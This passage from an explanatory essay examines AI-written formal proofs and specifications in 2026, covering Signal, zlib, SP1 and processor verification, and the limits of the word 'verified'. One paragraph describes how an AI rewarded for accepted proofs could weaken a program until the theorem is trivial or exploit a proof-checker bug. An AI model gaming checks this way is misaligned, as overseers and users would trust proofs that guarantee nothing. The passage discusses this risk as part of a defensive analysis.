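Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal has a similar limit. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that AI agents wrote over three million lines of proof about Signal's main cryptographic protections, down to the machine instructions. The proof establishes much more than the absence of crashes. However, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), it covers a small test program for one-to-one conversations and leaves out the rest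 of Signal's library.

### Specifications written by AI

If people can't write or review enough specifications, AI could write them too, though several studies from 2026 suggest that it does this less reliably than it writes proofs.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) tested the model Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real problems in software projects. A quarter of the fixes that passed the projects' tests were wrong for some input. The model solved 85% of the problems without a formal specification and 95% when researchers supplied a correct one. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit.

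Many faulty specifications do no harm, because verification tools reject them. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that AI models often wrote specifications that didn't compile or were too weak for a proof. Omissions made up 58% of the errors, and incorrect statements only 4%. Few specifications contradicted themselves. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a verifier given a contradictory specification would approve any program.

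A faulty specification is dangerous when a system can be proved to meet it. The specification may require too little, as the hoist's first one did. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that a correctly formed specification can still express the wrong relation.

AI can also copy a mistake from the code into the specification. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of ten items or more, but its program gives one only above ten. An AI that reads both the requirement and the program may write "above ten" in the specification. The proof then succeeds, and a customer with ten items pays full price. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models incorrect programs and looked for specifications that those programs satisfied. These were much rarer than specifications that failed, but every model produced some. In one setting, GPT-5.4-mini produced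 17 that repeated the code's mistake and 12 that were too weak to exclude it.

It might help if the AI that writes the specification never sees the program. It then can't copy the program's mistakes, although it can still misunderstand the requirement.

### Faults in what the new proofs assume

The trusted base also still fails. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing the verified version of the compression library zlib, which AI had rewritten in Lean, exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. The runtime is unverified code that every Lean program needs to run, so the fault was outside the verified program but could affect anyone who ran it.

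Some assumptions are easy to miss because they are deep in the proof. The Ethereum Foundation audited a proof about SP1, software that lets one computer convince another that it has run a program correctly. The proof assumed that the system's memory is consistent and relied on several lookup tables without verifying them. The developers had disclosed these assumptions, but somebody who saw only the word "verified" wouldn't know about them. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines another weakness of such systems. If a compiler mistranslates a program, the system will correctly prove that the mistranslated version ran.

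Using AI to write proofs adds a problem that seL4's developers didn't have. A person who writes a proof wants the theorem to be true, but training may reward an AI simply for getting a proof accepted. The AI could then weaken the program until the theorem is trivial, or exploit a fault in the proof checker. The project by Anthropic and Theorem penalised changes to the libraries and logged them for audit. Keles reports that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider whether an AI exploited a bug in the checker. An AI might search a world model for errors in the same way, but a proof checker is small enough for experts to examine closely.

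### Whether the difficulty has moved

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells help with both, but Lim and colleagues reached the same conclusion, and the *SWE-Proof* results support it. Giving the model a correct specification improved its results by ten percentage points, but letting it write its own didn't improve them.

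Anthropic published specifications for programs that Claude couldn't prove, and nobody has yet proved the harnesses that Lim and colleagues wrote. AI can also help with specifications. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), AI agents wrote most of a proof about a multicore processor. They also noticed that one specification allowed behaviour it shouldn't, gave examples and proposed the right correction. The researchers reviewed about 500 lines of definitions by hand, a reasonable amount for people to read.

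When proofs become easier to produce, having one is weaker evidence that the proven property matters. Keles points out that when verification took years, people could assume that a careful researcher hadn't spent them on a trivial property. The assumption could be wrong, but twenty person-years of work on seL4 did suggest that its theorem was worth proving. If a model can produce a proof over a weekend, the word "verified" gives a buyer much less information. Keles wants people to state which properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified".

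Almost all this evidence concerns computers, which people designed to follow rules. In her reply to the critics, Ammann concedes that existing verified systems are simpler than those guaranteed safe AI would need, and that they took a lot of labour to create. She expects AI to help build the models as well as the proofs. The results of 2026 support her view that AI can reduce the labour of proof, at least for software. None of these projects had to model a patient, a crowd or an ecosystem, so they don't show whether AI will also reduce the labour of building such models.
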